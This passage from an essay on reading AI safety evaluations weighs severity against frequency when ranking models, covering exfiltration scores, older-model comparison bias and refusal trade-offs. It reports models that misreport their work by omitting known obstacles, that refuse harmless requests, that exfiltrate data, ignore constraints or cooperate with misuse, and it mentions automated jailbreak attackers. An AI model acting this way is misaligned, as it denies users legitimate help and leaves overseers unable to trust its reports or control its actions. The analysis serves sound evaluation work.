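| Data exfiltration, with policy | 8.5 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.5 |

Astra had the lowest rate, or tied for it, in all seven categories of misbehaviour, both with and without the policy. The policy shrank its overall lead over Sol from 15.4 points to 5.0, which is an ordinal interaction. Its lead over Terra on data exfiltration fell from 5.3 points to 0.1, too small to distinguish from a tie. Luna and Sol switched ranks when OpenAI added the policy, but the gap between them was about a point both with and without it and may be noise.

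OpenAI's average reduction of 53% comes from simulating Astra's use on the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI says the figure is more informative about risk inside the company than about outside use. A customer's mix of tasks may differ from the one tested. OpenAI also warns that finding no failures on a test doesn't establish that Astra will be reliable in other settings.

A comparison with an older model has a further weakness when the test consists of that model's known failures. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases its existing models handled badly, and it had automated attackers write jailbreaks against past GPT models. An old model will do badly on such prompts partly because testers chose ones that made it fail, so a new model can look better even if it has just as many weaknesses elsewhere. OpenAI reduced this problem by also using attackers and tests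 that had played no part in Astra's training. But The Next Web (2026) pointed out that all the figures came from OpenAI and that nobody had independently reproduced them when it released the model.

Anthropic's statements about Mythos 5.1 describe a crossover. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely to ignore explicit constraints. So neither model is safer in every family, and the overall "slight regression" depends on how much of the audit concerned each behaviour.

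Some common wordings fit none of the four claims. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 rates it better than Sonnet 4.6 "on most alignment measures", with minor regressions on others. This wording, like any count of families won, treats a severe regression the same as a trivial one. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar summary from OpenAI's next system card: the new models performed like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Naming the exception helps because users who depend on those reports can see that the newer models are worse for that purpose.

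Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is acceptable by comparing it with an earlier one, Fable 5. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". The argument depends on how well Anthropic judged Fable 5 and how well it searched for new problems in Opus 5. By September, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made Anthropic less certain, it was rating the alignment risk from its latest model as low instead of very low.

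### When someone has to choose

A buyer or regulator could reply that these distinctions don't help them decide. A hospital has to choose a model, and a regulator has to allow a release or block it. Close competitors usually change rank in at least one family, so anyone who waits for a model that is safer in every family may never find one. Harms also differ greatly in severity, so a small lead on unnecessary refusals shouldn't cancel out a small deficit on weapons. A tester who publishes a table of scores without weighting the families leaves the weighting to readers who know less about the tests. Treating the families equally is also a choice of weights, and judging each model by its worst family puts all the weight on that family.

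I think this is mostly right. Sometimes a buyer can avoid the choice by using one model for agent tasks and another for answering questions, and a regulator can approve a model for some uses only. Otherwise somebody has to decide how to weigh one harm against another, and testing can't settle that.

The weight on a family of scenarios should reflect both how often they occur and how much harm a failure does. In the discussion of refusal thresholds, the strict model's refusal rate was 24 points higher than the lenient model's on both harmful and harmless requests. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the strict model complies with 24 fewer harmful requests but refuses 2,376 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if complying with a harmful request is more than 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That seems plausible when the harmful request is for help with explosives,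 but not when it is for a rude limerick.

Ranking models by the 2025 results on factual questions involves a similar choice about how to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the good of a right one. When OpenAI asked short questions without web access, its models nearly always attempted an answer, while the Claude models often declined. o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 50 right, and another answers 30 and gets 15 right. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the model that usually declines is better, at −15 against −50. If a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right one does good, the model that always answers is better, at 25 against 7.5.

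Developers already make such judgments. In one summary of its second audit, Anthropic added up the severity ratings in each category of harm, so ten responses rated 1 counted as much as one rated 10. OpenAI's figure of 53% fewer flags covers only those at severity 3 or above. Both choices are reasonable, but they are policy choices, and a public regulator might make them differently from a company that sells models.

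Anyone who publishes an overall verdict should therefore report the severity weights separately from the estimates of how often each scenario occurs. Usage records can correct those estimates, but people can settle the weights only by argument. The report should include who chose the weights and whether they did so before seeing the scores. It should also list every tested family in which the recommended model did worse, and the important uses that nobody tested. It should include the break-even point, like the 99 above, so that a reader who thinks a harmful answer is only 20 times as bad as a needless refusal can see that the other model is the better choice.
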